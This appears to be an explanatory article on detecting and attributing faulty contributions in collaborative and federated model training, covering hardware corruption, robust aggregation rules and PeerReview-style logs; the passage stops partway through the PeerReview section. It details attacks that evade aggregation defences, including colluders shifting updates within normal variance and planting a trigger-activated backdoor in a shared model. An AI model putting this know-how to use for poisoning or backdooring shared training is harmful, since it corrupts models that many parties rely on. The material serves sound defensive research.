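# Detecting and attributing faulty contributions in collaborative model training

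## How models are trained collaboratively and how a contribution can be faulty

In collaborative model training, several parties jointly train one machine-learning model, each contributing computing power, data or both. The parties may be hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model but cannot exchange patient records, research groups that each own a few processors, or strangers who connect their computers to a public project over the internet. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are normally trained in data centres with thousands of GPUs, the processors used for most such training. Pooling resources is one way for people without a data centre to train a large model. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) place such efforts in the tradition of volunteer computing projects like Folding@home and identify trust in individual participants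 as a major obstacle to wider use. A single participant that sends incorrect results, through malice or a computing error, can undo everyone else's progress.

Distributed systems researchers have developed methods for identifying faulty members of a network, using logs that no member can alter undetected and checks that produce evidence against the member responsible. Whether these methods also work for collaborative training depends on what participants send one another and how those contributions can be faulty.

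### One round of shared training

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, which determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word of a text. The loss measures how far those probabilities were from the words that followed. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss.

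For each adjustment the computer takes a batch of example texts, runs the formula forwards to obtain the loss, and then works backwards to find how quickly the loss would rise if a given weight rose slightly. The resulting list of slopes, one for every weight, is the gradient. Shifting each weight a little against its slope lowers the loss on that batch. If w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and α for the step size, the rule is

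new w = w − α · g

Several participants can share this work. Suppose three of them hold identical copies of a model in which one weight is 0.50. Each uses a different batch, and they compute slopes of 2, 3 and 4 for this weight. They exchange these slopes and average them to get 3. With a step size of 0.01, all three lower the weight to 0.47, so their copies remain identical and the next round can start. Averaging the gradients from three equally large batches gives the gradient of one batch three times the size, so the group takes the same step that a single machine would take with three times the work.

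A participant's update is whatever it sends to change the shared model. In this example, the update is the gradient itself. Practical systems refine the rule. The widely used optimizer AdamW, for instance, keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each step by them, so repeating a step later requires both the weights and these running averages (the optimizer state). A saved copy of both is a checkpoint.

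### Ways of dividing the work

In data-parallel training, every participant holds the complete model and works on different examples, as in the round just described. In the simplest version, a central server collects the gradients, averages them and sends out the new weights. The server's traffic grows with the number of participants, and Gorbunov and colleagues note that the server eventually cannot keep up. Most large systems therefore use all-reduce, a family of protocols in which the participants do the averaging among themselves. In one variant, butterfly all-reduce, each participant cuts its gradient into as many slices as there are participants. Each participant then collects its assigned slice from all the others, averages the versions and sends the result back. This spreads the load evenly, but no participant sees another's complete update, and each can falsify the slice it averages.

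Averaging after every batch requires fast connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that exchanging gradients once for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a residential line of a few hundred megabits per second, while a data centre completes a whole step in under a second. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that a model of 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years to train this way.

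The usual remedy is to communicate less often. Each participant r starts from the shared weights θ, takes a number of steps alone on its own examples, arrives at weights θᵣ, and sends only the difference:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

This difference is the pseudo-gradient. The group averages the pseudo-gradients of all R participants and applies the result as if it were an ordinary gradient:

new θ = θ − α · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

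With α = 1, the outcome is the average of the participants' weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 local steps per round and compressed the differences more than 146-fold before sending them. Local steps save bandwidth but make the work harder to check. Another participant can verify a gradient by repeating one step, but to verify a pseudo-gradient it has to repeat all 30 in order, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

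Both methods require every participant to have room for the whole model, but pipeline-parallel training does not. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and in a pipeline each participant holds only a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The participant receives intermediate results (activations) from the previous stage, computes its part and passes the output on. After the last stage computes the loss, the stages pass slopes back in reverse order, and each stage computes the gradient for its own weights. The system that Avraham and colleagues built at the company Pluralis Research has seven stages with several participants in each, and participants on the same stage average part of their weights every 20 steps.

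A participant in a pipeline can thus do damage both through the weights it contributes to an average and through the intermediate results its neighbours use. The second kind of damage is hard to trace. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that a small corruption in an early stage can grow as it passes through later layers and become noticeable only several stages later, where a check may flag an honest participant.

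The purpose of federated learning is instead to keep data private. A hospital or phone receives the current weights from a server, trains on its own records, and returns only an update, often a pseudo-gradient. The computation is the same as in data-parallel training with local steps, but updates are much harder to check. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that the training data is public, so any participant can recompute another's update. Nobody outside a hospital can recompute the hospital's update, and if its patients are unusual, its honest updates will be unusual too.

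As of late 2026, the largest completed run open to anyone with suitable hardware appears to be the one Lidin and colleagues reported in March 2026. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The public run that Avraham and colleagues reported in July had a smaller model of 8.6 billion weights, but 330 machines contributed to it, joining and leaving over 40 days. Models with more than 72 billion weights have been trained across the internet only in demonstrations. Examples include a two-day run on 48 GPUs, closed to untrusted participants, that Cruz describes in *Orion-100B*, and a test with 176 billion weights on four machines that Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week*.

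### Causes of faulty contributions

Distributed-systems research calls a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, including by colluding with others. The term covers every cause of deviation, which is convenient for proofs. Holding participants accountable requires separating the causes, because the cause affects whether a fault recurs when someone repeats the work and what should happen to the participant afterwards.

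Even an honest, careful participant can make a faulty contribution if its hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. This is called silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that the error-correcting codes in computer memory protect stored data but cannot catch mistakes made during a calculation. Ageing components, manufacturing defects and radiation can cause such mistakes. They cite company reports that silent data corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models every week or two, and that Meta counted six such disruptions in a 54-day run.

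*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Engineers launched ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. It spiked again in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at different steps than before, whereas a programming error would typically have caused a spike at the same step each time. The engineers took the suspect machines out of service and confirmed that one GPU was defective. Testing machines before they join a run would have been of limited help, because tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases at ByteDance, while 40% appeared about a year into service. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

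*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that faulty machines often altered a model's weights without causing a jump in the loss. The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy partner, in a set-up where any two healthy machines give exactly the same results. The loss curves nearly coincided while the weights drifted apart. One machine showed no deviation for its first 450 steps. The errors were mostly small, and in the worst case the gradient was off by 5.1% of its length. The researchers also used the faulty machines to fine-tune an existing model (train it further for particular tasks). Most results were as good as those from healthy hardware, but one model scored zero on a question-answering test on which its healthy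 counterpart scored 91%.

Each of those models was trained on one machine. In a shared run, averaging divides such an error by the number of participants and spreads it to every copy of the model. Some faults produce a NaN ("not a number"), the computer's code for an invalid result, which averaging can't reduce because any average that includes a NaN is also NaN.

Silent errors are also intermittent. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, about one every two million GPU-hours. Most triggered no alarm in the training software. One defective GPU ran the same small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. A participant with such a GPU who repeats a disputed computation will probably get the right answer the second time, and will have no way to explain the first result. All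 these figures come from professionally maintained data centres, and there is little reason to expect home computers to do better.

Software can make a contribution faulty even when the hardware works properly. A participant may run an outdated version of the program or set the wrong step size. It may also work from old weights. This is normal for a newcomer to an open run, because training continues while it downloads the latest checkpoint. Avraham and colleagues explain that a newcomer would drag the average backwards if it contributed immediately. In their system, a newcomer that is more than three steps behind only receives the averaged weights for 400 steps, then computes on real examples for another 100 steps without affecting the average.

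Other participants skip the work, which is tempting when a run pays for contributions. Dolatabadi and colleagues include in their catalogue of attacks a participant that sends a constant, such as a list of zeros, and one that resends its own results from some steps earlier. A zero update from one of n participants multiplies the average of the others' updates by (n − 1)/n, so it does little harm per round in a large group. A freeloader who wants to keep collecting rewards has good reason to keep the harm small. An old result may look exactly the same whether its sender was cheating or had a stalled program, and inspecting the message cannot show which.

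Saboteurs, who want the run to fail, can reverse the signs in a gradient, multiply it by a large factor, or add noise of about the same size as the genuine values so that the result does not stand out. Open runs do attract saboteurs. Cruz recounts that the first public launch of the system behind Orion-100B, in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

A participant who plants a backdoor, by contrast, wants the training to succeed. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model can perform normally. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training examples. The participant may process these examples correctly, in which case repeating the computation reproduces the harmful update exactly.

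### Tolerance, detection and attribution

Tolerating a fault means ending up with a good model despite it. Robust aggregation aims to do this by replacing the plain average with a rule, such as a median, that limits the influence of outliers, and it can do so without identifying who caused the fault. Detection means finding out that a fault has occurred. Attribution also links the fault to a named participant, with evidence that others can check.

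The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues combines tolerance, detection and attribution. It tolerates faulty gradients by limiting how far any one gradient can shift the average. It detects them by having randomly chosen participants recompute the gradients of others and report discrepancies. For attribution, every participant publishes a hash of its gradient (a short fingerprint that practically no other data would match) before anyone knows whose work will be checked. If one participant accuses another, the whole group can recompute the gradient, compare its hash with the published one, and ban the accused or, if the accusation was false, the accuser.

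Even an organisation that owns all the machines can find it much easier to detect faults than to attribute them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta with about 32,000 GPUs, in which numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. The engineers eventually traced them all to seven machines, but individual investigations took from several hours to several days. In one instance, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers knew which server held which part of the model, so they could identify the server from the position of the weights. This method does not work in plain data-parallel training, because every participant contributes to every weight.

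The three-participant example shows how little can be learned about individual contributions from the model alone. The honest slopes were 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 3. Suppose the third participant sends 13 instead of 4. The average becomes 6, and the weight moves from 0.50 to 0.44 instead of 0.47. Someone who knows the step size and the weights before and after the update can work out that the three slopes added up to 18. But 2 + 3 + 13 is 18, and so are 2 + 12 + 4, 11 + 3 + 4 and 6 + 6 + 6, so any of the three participants could have sent a faulty slope, or none of them.

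Looking at more weights does not help, because each one adds one known sum and three unknown contributions. Further rounds do not help either, because after the first bad update the honest participants compute their gradients from weights that are already wrong, so their updates also contain the error. If the third participant knows that the others will send a and b, it can produce any average T by sending 3T − a − b.

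A record of the individual updates would show that the third participant sent 13, provided nobody could have altered the entry or forged the sender's name. It would not show that 13 was wrong, because a correct computation on an unusual batch of examples can produce an unusual slope. To check, someone has to repeat the computation from the same weights, with the same batch and settings, and see whether the result is 13 or 4.

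## Robust aggregation and the cases where it fails

In the three-participant example, a participant that knew the others' slopes could produce any average it liked, even if the participants had different fixed weights. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, credit early work with proving that no linear rule (a weighted sum of the updates) withstands even one attacker. Robust aggregation therefore uses nonlinear rules, which usually take far less computation than repeating any participant's work.

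### The main rules

Let n be the number of participants, q the number of Byzantine ones, and δ = q/n their share. Let x₁ to xₙ be the participants' updates, each a list with one number per model weight.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that handle every weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value:

output for weight j = median(x₁[j], …, xₙ[j])

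The trimmed mean drops the k largest and the k smallest values, with k at least as large as q, and averages the others:

output for weight j = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2k)

Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. It gives each one a score,

score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − q − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

and outputs the single update with the lowest score. The rest of the round's work goes to waste.

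Centered clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v, normally the result of the previous round, and limits how far any update can pull the result away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of v counts in full. One that lies farther away counts as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction. The same paper combines the rule with momentum, so that each participant sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

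mᵢ = (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · (previous mᵢ)

Suppose five participants each compute a slope for the same weight. Four are honest and send 2, 3, 4 and 6, which average 3.75. The fifth sends 13, or 1,300 in a cruder attack.

| Rule | Output if the fifth sends 13 | Output if the fifth sends 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.6 | 263 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Krum (q = 1) | 3 | 3 |
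| Centered clipping (v = 4, τ = 3) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

All four robust rules limit the damage, but none returns 3.75. Doing that reliably requires knowing which value to leave out.

### What the rules guarantee

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates, and x̄ the average of the honest updates. A rule is robust up to a share δmax if, for every δ below that share, its output x̂ satisfies

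E‖x̂ − x̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

for some constant c. With no attackers, or with honest updates that are all identical, the rule must return the exact honest average. They also showed that no rule can push the error below the order of δρ², and that the error can be unlimited once δ exceeds one half. The spread of the honest updates is thus the room in which attackers can work.

The median and the trimmed mean tolerate any minority of Byzantine participants. Krum requires n − 2q > 2, where n is the number of participants and q the number of attackers, so it tolerates 11 attackers among 25 participants but not 12. The proof for centered clipping covers only attacker shares of up to 10%, with the constant c = 4,000. No attempt was made to tighten either number, and the rule was also tested against larger shares.

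Yin and colleagues obtained sharper results for the case where every participant holds h examples from the same source. For a bowl-shaped loss, the trimmed mean has an error of order δ/√h + 1/√(hn), which matches the best that any method can achieve. The noise in one participant's gradient scales as 1/√h, and the attackers can shift the result by about δ times that noise. The median's error has an additional term of order 1/h.

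These rates depend on assumptions about the shape of the gradient noise, and they leave out the number of weights, d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under a weaker assumption, the median and the trimmed mean have a worst-case error of order σ√(δd), where σ measures the noise, while the best achievable order is σ√δ. The two differ by a factor of √d, which is about 31,600 for a model with a billion weights.

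Some aggregation rules can fail without any attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, a gap that persists however many participants contribute. They also trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Every participant was honest and used one image at a time. Training with the median or a related rule stalled at 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because the rule kept discarding the gradients of the rarer ones. Training with centered clipping or the trimmed mean did not stall at that level. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that skewed gradients are typical of language tasks.

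### Colluders inside the normal spread

The rules remove values that lie far from the others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, asked how much harm colluders can do with values that do not. Suppose the honest values for one weight follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and all the attackers send μ − zσ. If enough honest participants happen to lie even farther out on the same side, the attackers' value becomes the median. The number of honest participants they need is

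s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − q

and the largest usable shift z follows from

Φ(z) = (n − q − s) / (n − q)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean.

If 7 of 16 participants are attackers, they need s = 9 − 7 = 2 of the nine honest values to fall beyond their own, so Φ(z) = 7/9 and z is about 0.76. In ascending order, the sixteen values then begin with two honest ones, followed by the attackers' seven identical values in positions three to nine. The median is the average of the eighth and ninth values, which both belong to the attackers. The number of honest values that fall that far out varies by chance. It is at least two for roughly six weights in ten, and for the others the median lands somewhat closer to the honest mean. The attackers do not need to see anyone else's update, because they can estimate μ and σ from gradients computed on their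 own data.

The first version of the paper used the fraction (n − s)/n, which gives a shift of 1.15 here. That is too large, because only about one of nine honest values would lie beyond it. The version reviewed for NeurIPS 2019 counts only honest participants and gives 0.76.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on 51 participants who trained a small network to sort photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). About a fifth of the participants colluded and shifted every weight by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value under Krum, by 45% under the trimmed mean, and by 52% under Bulyan, which combines the two. It fell by only 28% under the plain average, because a shift of one standard deviation by a fifth of the participants moves the average by only 0.2 standard deviations. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of participants colluded.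 For 10 colluders among 51 participants, the formula allows a shift of only about 0.3 standard deviations, so the attackers did not control the median in the main runs. The attack depends on honest gradients varying enough to hide it, according to the abstract of the published *A Little Is Enough*.

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) shows that a guaranteed bound on the distance between the output and the true gradient does not ensure that training makes progress. For the loss to fall, the two must point in broadly the same direction, so that their inner product is positive. Near the end of training the true gradient is short, so an output can be close to it and still point the opposite way. In the paper's example, three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the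 wrong direction.

The median can provably fail in this way whenever attackers are one short of half and every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − q − 1). The gradient shrinks as training converges while the noise remains, so its coordinates eventually fall below this threshold.

Krum can fail when all attackers send the same vector, a small negative multiple of the honest average. The attackers are then one another's nearest neighbours, at distance zero. With n participants, q of them attackers, and n − 2q = 3, only two of the distances in an attacker's score involve honest participants, whereas every distance in an honest participant's score is greater than zero. Krum therefore selects the attackers' vector if the group is large enough. If the attackers send the exact negative of the honest average, 18 attackers among 39 participants are enough, provided the honest updates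 are neither too close together nor too far from their mean.

### Small biases over many rounds

A shift of a fraction of a standard deviation does little harm in one round, but it can steer the model if it is repeated in the same direction for thousands of rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of aggregation rules cannot prevent this, however well they work within each round.

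The proof concerns rules whose result stays the same when the senders' names are shuffled within each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property, as does every rule that uses only the current round. Suppose 100 participants draw examples from a common public dataset, and in every round about ten of them send a slope of 10 while the others send 0. Everyone may be honest, with one batch in ten yielding 10, in which case the correct average is 1. Or the correct slope may be 0, with the same ten attackers sending 10 every time. The numbers in each round are the same in both cases if the senders' names are ignored, so any of these rules must produce the same result in both and be wrong in at least one.

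Their theorem generalises the point. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ and gradient noise of variance σ², there are problems on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

δσ² / μ

however long training lasts, provided the number of attackers grows slowly with the number of rounds. The flatter the bowl, the larger the error.

A record of who sent each update shows within a few rounds whether everyone is honest, because the slope of 10 then comes from different participants each time instead of always from the same ten. Momentum builds a simple form of this record into the updates. With β = 0.9, each message averages roughly the last ten gradients. Honest noise is independent from round to round, so its variance falls about tenfold and its standard deviation about threefold, while a constant bias does not shrink. A shift of 0.76 standard deviations in the raw gradients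 therefore becomes one of about 2.4 in the averaged ones, which a robust rule can cut off. Attackers can respond with a smaller shift, but it does less harm.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when momentum is combined with any rule that meets their definition of robustness, the average squared gradient falls at a rate of order √((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ)) over T rounds, if β rises suitably with T. The error then tends to zero as T grows, even with attackers present. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, 5 or 11 of them attackers depending on the attack, momentum improved nearly all the rules, and centered clipping with momentum came close to training without attackers.

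The proof requires the attackers to be the same participants throughout. If a different group can misbehave in every round, the lower bound applies to all methods, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is difficult in an open run, where a machine can leave and return under a new name with a clean history. Gorbunov and colleagues use centered clipping to limit each gradient's influence. They add their random audits because attackers can get around such a limit by attacking over many steps.

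### Honest participants with different data

Suppose that 100 hospitals train a model on private records, and that the same ten send a slope of 10 in every round while the other 90 send slopes that average 0. The ten could be attackers or the only hospitals that treat a certain disease. The correct average is 0 if they are attackers and 1 if they are honest, so any output is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Observing more rounds does not help, because honest hospitals with unusual patients would also send unusual updates in every round.

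Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a lower bound. Let ζ² be a bound on the average squared distance between one honest participant's true gradient and the overall one. There are problems on which every algorithm ends with a squared gradient of at least the order of

δζ²

regardless of how many gradients the participants compute. Unlike the bound for rules without memory, this one cannot be escaped with momentum, because ζ² measures lasting differences between participants and not noise.

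The same paper introduced an attack that uses no abnormal values. Every attacker copies the update of one honest participant, so that participant's data counts several times over. In a digit-recognition test with 5 mimics among 25 participants, all the rules stayed above 90% accuracy when everyone had similar data. When honest participants held different digits, the mimics caused large drops in accuracy, as the middle column of this table shows.

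| Rule | Accuracy with 5 mimics | The same, with buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Centered clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The last column shows the paper's proposed remedy, bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in buckets of s, and applies the robust rule to the bucket averages. These averages differ less from one another than the individual hospitals' updates do, and their squared spread falls in expectation by a factor of s. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. Five attackers among 25 participants can spoil 5 of 13 buckets when s is two, and 5 of 9, a majority, when s is three.

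Another weakness, which *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out, is that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the shuffles. In some rounds the buckets may differ as much as the original updates, and attackers have their best opportunity in those rounds.

In theory, training can also avoid the lower bound if the model can fit all honest participants' data at once. Their gradients then approach zero together, so an attacker's update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved convergence to an optimum under such a condition, provided the attackers' share is small enough relative to the remaining disagreement among honest participants. They expect most realistic settings to satisfy the condition, but this is less clear for a language model that passes once over far more text than it can memorise.

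### Giskard and the state of the rules in 2026

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes a coordinate-wise median among up to a million participants without a central server and without revealing anyone's update. Sorting encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation, so it finds the median by counting. For each weight, a committee announces a trial value p. Each participant privately compares its own number with p and submits 1 if its number is at most p and 0 otherwise. If the total exceeds half the participants, the median is at most p, and the next trial value is lower; otherwise it is higher. Each trial halves the interval, so reaching a precision of r within the range from −u to u takes about log₂(2u/r) trials.

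Participants split each bit into secret shares and send them to a small committee. The committee checks that b · (1 − b) = 0, which holds only if b is 0 or 1, and replaces anything else with 0. It adds up the valid bits without learning them. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a root committee, which adds random noise for privacy and reveals only the noisy count. A Byzantine participant can still submit the wrong bit, but this changes a count by at most one. The median alone would tolerate any minority of attackers, but the cryptography and the need for mostly honest committees lower the limit to a quarter of all participants.

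Without the privacy noise, the result for each weight lies within √κ honest standard deviations of the honest average, apart from half the search precision, where

κ = (n − f) / (⌈n/2⌉ − f)

and f is the number of attackers. For 25 attackers among 100 participants, κ is 3 and the limit is 1.73 standard deviations. The guarantee thus leaves ample room for attacks of the "A Little Is Enough" kind, which need only a fraction of one.

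Touat and colleagues measured the consequences with 25 attackers among 100 participants. They ran the rules without encryption and gave the attackers full knowledge of the honest updates and of the rule. They tested Giskard's median, the trimmed mean and CAF, a filter that finds the directions in which updates vary most and gives less weight to updates that stand out along those directions. The table shows the highest accuracy reached on CIFAR-10, where guessing yields 10%.

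| Participants' data | Attack | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly alike | Fall of Empires | 57% | 48% | 70% |
| Nearly alike | A Little Is Enough | 48% | 43% | 70% |
| Moderately different | Fall of Empires | 21% | 26% | 59% |
| Moderately different | A Little Is Enough | 31% | 27% | 67% |
| Very different | Fall of Empires | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| Very different | A Little Is Enough | 19% | 10% | 63% |

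Seven years after their publication, the two attacks still reduce the accuracy of the median and the trimmed mean to little better than guessing when data differs strongly between participants. On handwritten digits the rules performed much better, and all three stayed at 96% or above when the data differed moderately. CAF is clearly the most robust of the three, although its runs under "A Little Is Enough" stalled and ended early. Giskard cannot use CAF because it is too complex to run efficiently on encrypted updates.

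Secrecy also requires a lot of network traffic. With 10% Byzantine participants, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest member of a network of 1,000 would exchange 392 gigabytes to find the median of a single number in ten questions. In a network of a million, the busiest member would exchange about two terabytes. Designs in which one committee does all the work can need up to 722 times as much. Even with the improved design, traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights, which makes it far from practical for training a language model.

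### Backdoors on rare inputs

The attackers described so far wanted the model to perform badly overall. An attacker who plants a backdoor can evade robust aggregation more easily, because the model has to misbehave only on inputs that contain the trigger.

Baruch and colleagues adapted their attack to this purpose. The colluders start from the average of their own updates and train the model further to give the wrong answer on inputs with the trigger. They minimise

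α · (loss on the trigger examples) + (1 − α) · (penalty for distance from the average)

where the penalty measures each weight's distance in units of the shift that the rule would tolerate. Finally they clamp every weight to the range μ ± zσ and all submit the result.

In one experiment, 12 of 51 participants colluded to make the model assign any image with a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner to class 0. Shifting their updates by at most 0.2 standard deviations was enough. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of images with the square under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of images with the square, and accuracy on normal images fell by four to eight points. A server training a model for a new task, without knowing what accuracy to expect, would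 have little reason to suspect an attack.

The plain average again weakened the attack, which worked on 37% of triggered digits and 7% of triggered photographs. But it gave no real protection, because with a shift of one standard deviation and more emphasis on the trigger, the backdoor worked on every triggered digit while accuracy on normal digits remained at 95.6%.

The guarantees offer little protection against backdoors because they only limit how far the output can be from the honest average, and a backdoor needs only a small shift in a suitable direction. Honest participants have no images with the square in the corner, so their gradients do almost nothing to correct the model's behaviour on such images. When participants have different data, backdoor updates are harder to distinguish from honest ones, because some honest updates also concern inputs that nobody else has. Karimireddy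 and colleagues call backdoors an open problem in both papers and restrict their results to overall accuracy.

### A Byzantine majority

All these rules assume that honest participants outnumber the others, and no refinement can remove this assumption if the updates are the only information available. Suppose 40 participants send values around 3 and 60 send values around −3. The correct average is about 3 if the smaller group is honest and about −3 if the larger group is, but the values alone cannot show which group is honest. In an open run, a majority may also be easy to obtain, because one party can pose as many participants in a Sybil attack.

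When robust aggregation fails, the remedy is information that the attackers do not control. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe two systems that use such information. Zeno ranks updates by their size and the estimated change in loss. It tolerates a Byzantine majority under strict assumptions about the smoothness of the loss and the noise in the gradients. ByGARS uses an auxiliary dataset to compute a reputation score for each participant, and weights updates by these scores. Whoever supplies the reference data must be trustworthy, and the data must resemble what honest participants hold. For example, a hospital with a rare speciality would score badly if the reference data included no patients like its own.

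An operator who owns the training data can instead give the same task to several participants and compare their results. The operator needs at least 2q + 1 copies of every task to recover the exact gradient despite q attackers, so tolerating five attackers takes eleven times the work. Konstantinidis and colleagues use fewer copies and compare the results to identify faulty participants. With seven participants and three copies, they create 35 tasks, one for each possible group of three, so any two participants share five tasks. An honest participant can disagree only with attackers, and there are at most q of them, so anyone who disagrees with more than q others must be faulty. This method assumes an honest majority and requires honest machines to return matching results for the same task.

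### Pipelines without comparable updates

Robust aggregation does not apply to the activations that participants pass along a pipeline. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that even participants on the same stage process different batches. The median of activations from three unrelated sentences is not useful for any of them. The next stage needs the activations for its specific input, and usually only one participant has computed them.

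In a pipeline, a robust rule can still combine the weights or gradients of participants who share a stage, but every stage then needs its own honest majority. This is a much stronger requirement than an honest majority overall. With seven stages of five participants each, three attackers among the 35 participants can control a stage if they are all on it.

### Outliers and culprits

Robust aggregation can protect the model without identifying who attacked it. In the five-participant example, the trimmed mean discarded both the attacker's 13 and an honest participant's 2. Krum keeps only one update per round, so it regularly rejects almost every honest participant. The median uses only the middle value for each weight, and with millions of weights, every participant's value is among the highest or lowest for some of them.

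An aggregation rule may reject a participant's updates round after round because the participant is malicious, or because it is an honest hospital with unusual patients. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude in the bucketing paper that a server cannot distinguish such a hospital's updates from an attack. An attacker who copies an ordinary participant, meanwhile, never stands out. Banning the participants with the most rejected updates could therefore remove the hospital, along with the only data on its patients, and keep the attacker.

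## PeerReview: logs, witnesses and proof of misbehaviour

Robust aggregation uses only the values of the updates, so it gives no sound basis for excluding anyone. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general way to get one in a network of machines whose owners do not trust one another. Every participant keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. A few other participants, its witnesses, check the log by running the same program on the same inputs.

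Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a network file server, a peer-to-peer email service and a system in which viewers of a video stream pass it on to one another. They did not design it for training neural networks. They call a participant correct if it runs the agreed program and follows PeerReview's rules, and faulty otherwise. A saboteur and the owner of a defective GPU are both faulty in this sense.

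### An exchange between three participants

Let A, B and C be the three participants who computed slopes of 2, 3 and 4 for the same weight. As in butterfly all-reduce, B is responsible for this weight, so A and C send B their slopes, and B averages all three and sends the result, 3, back to both. A and C also act as B's witnesses. For now, B's own slope counts as an outside input, like a sensor reading, and nobody checks how B computed it.

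Suppose B wants to damage only C's copy of the model, and sends the correct 3 to A but a 6 to C. A has no reason to be suspicious. Neither does C, because 6 would be the right answer if the other two slopes added up to 14. Telling different participants inconsistent things is called equivocation, and A and C can discover it only by comparing what they received.

### The log and its hash chain

An entry in B's log has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ and some content cₖ. If B behaves correctly, its log looks like this:

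| Number | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received | 2, from A |
| 2 | Received | 4, from C |
| 3 | Input | 3, B's own slope |
| 4 | Sent | 3, to A |
| 5 | Sent | 3, to C |

For each entry B also computes a hash,

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The chain starts from a value that everyone knows. Because every hash includes the one before it, h₅ depends on all five entries. If B later changed the 2 in the first entry to 11, all five hashes would change.

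This makes tampering visible only to someone who holds one of the earlier hashes. B therefore hands out authenticators, which are signed statements of the form

αₖ = σ_B(sₖ, hₖ)

Only B can produce the signature σ_B, but anyone can check it. A participant with B's authenticator for entry 5 can demand the log entries up to that point and recompute the hashes. If the final hash is not h₅, the authenticator proves that B tampered with its log. In the 2007 implementation, an authenticator took up 156 bytes regardless of the log's length.

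### Commitment to every message

Before B sends the average to A, it writes entry 4. It then attaches h₃, the number 4 and its signature to the message. A can use these to compute h₄ and check that the signature matches. If it matches, B is committed to having logged exactly this message. Otherwise, A discards the message.

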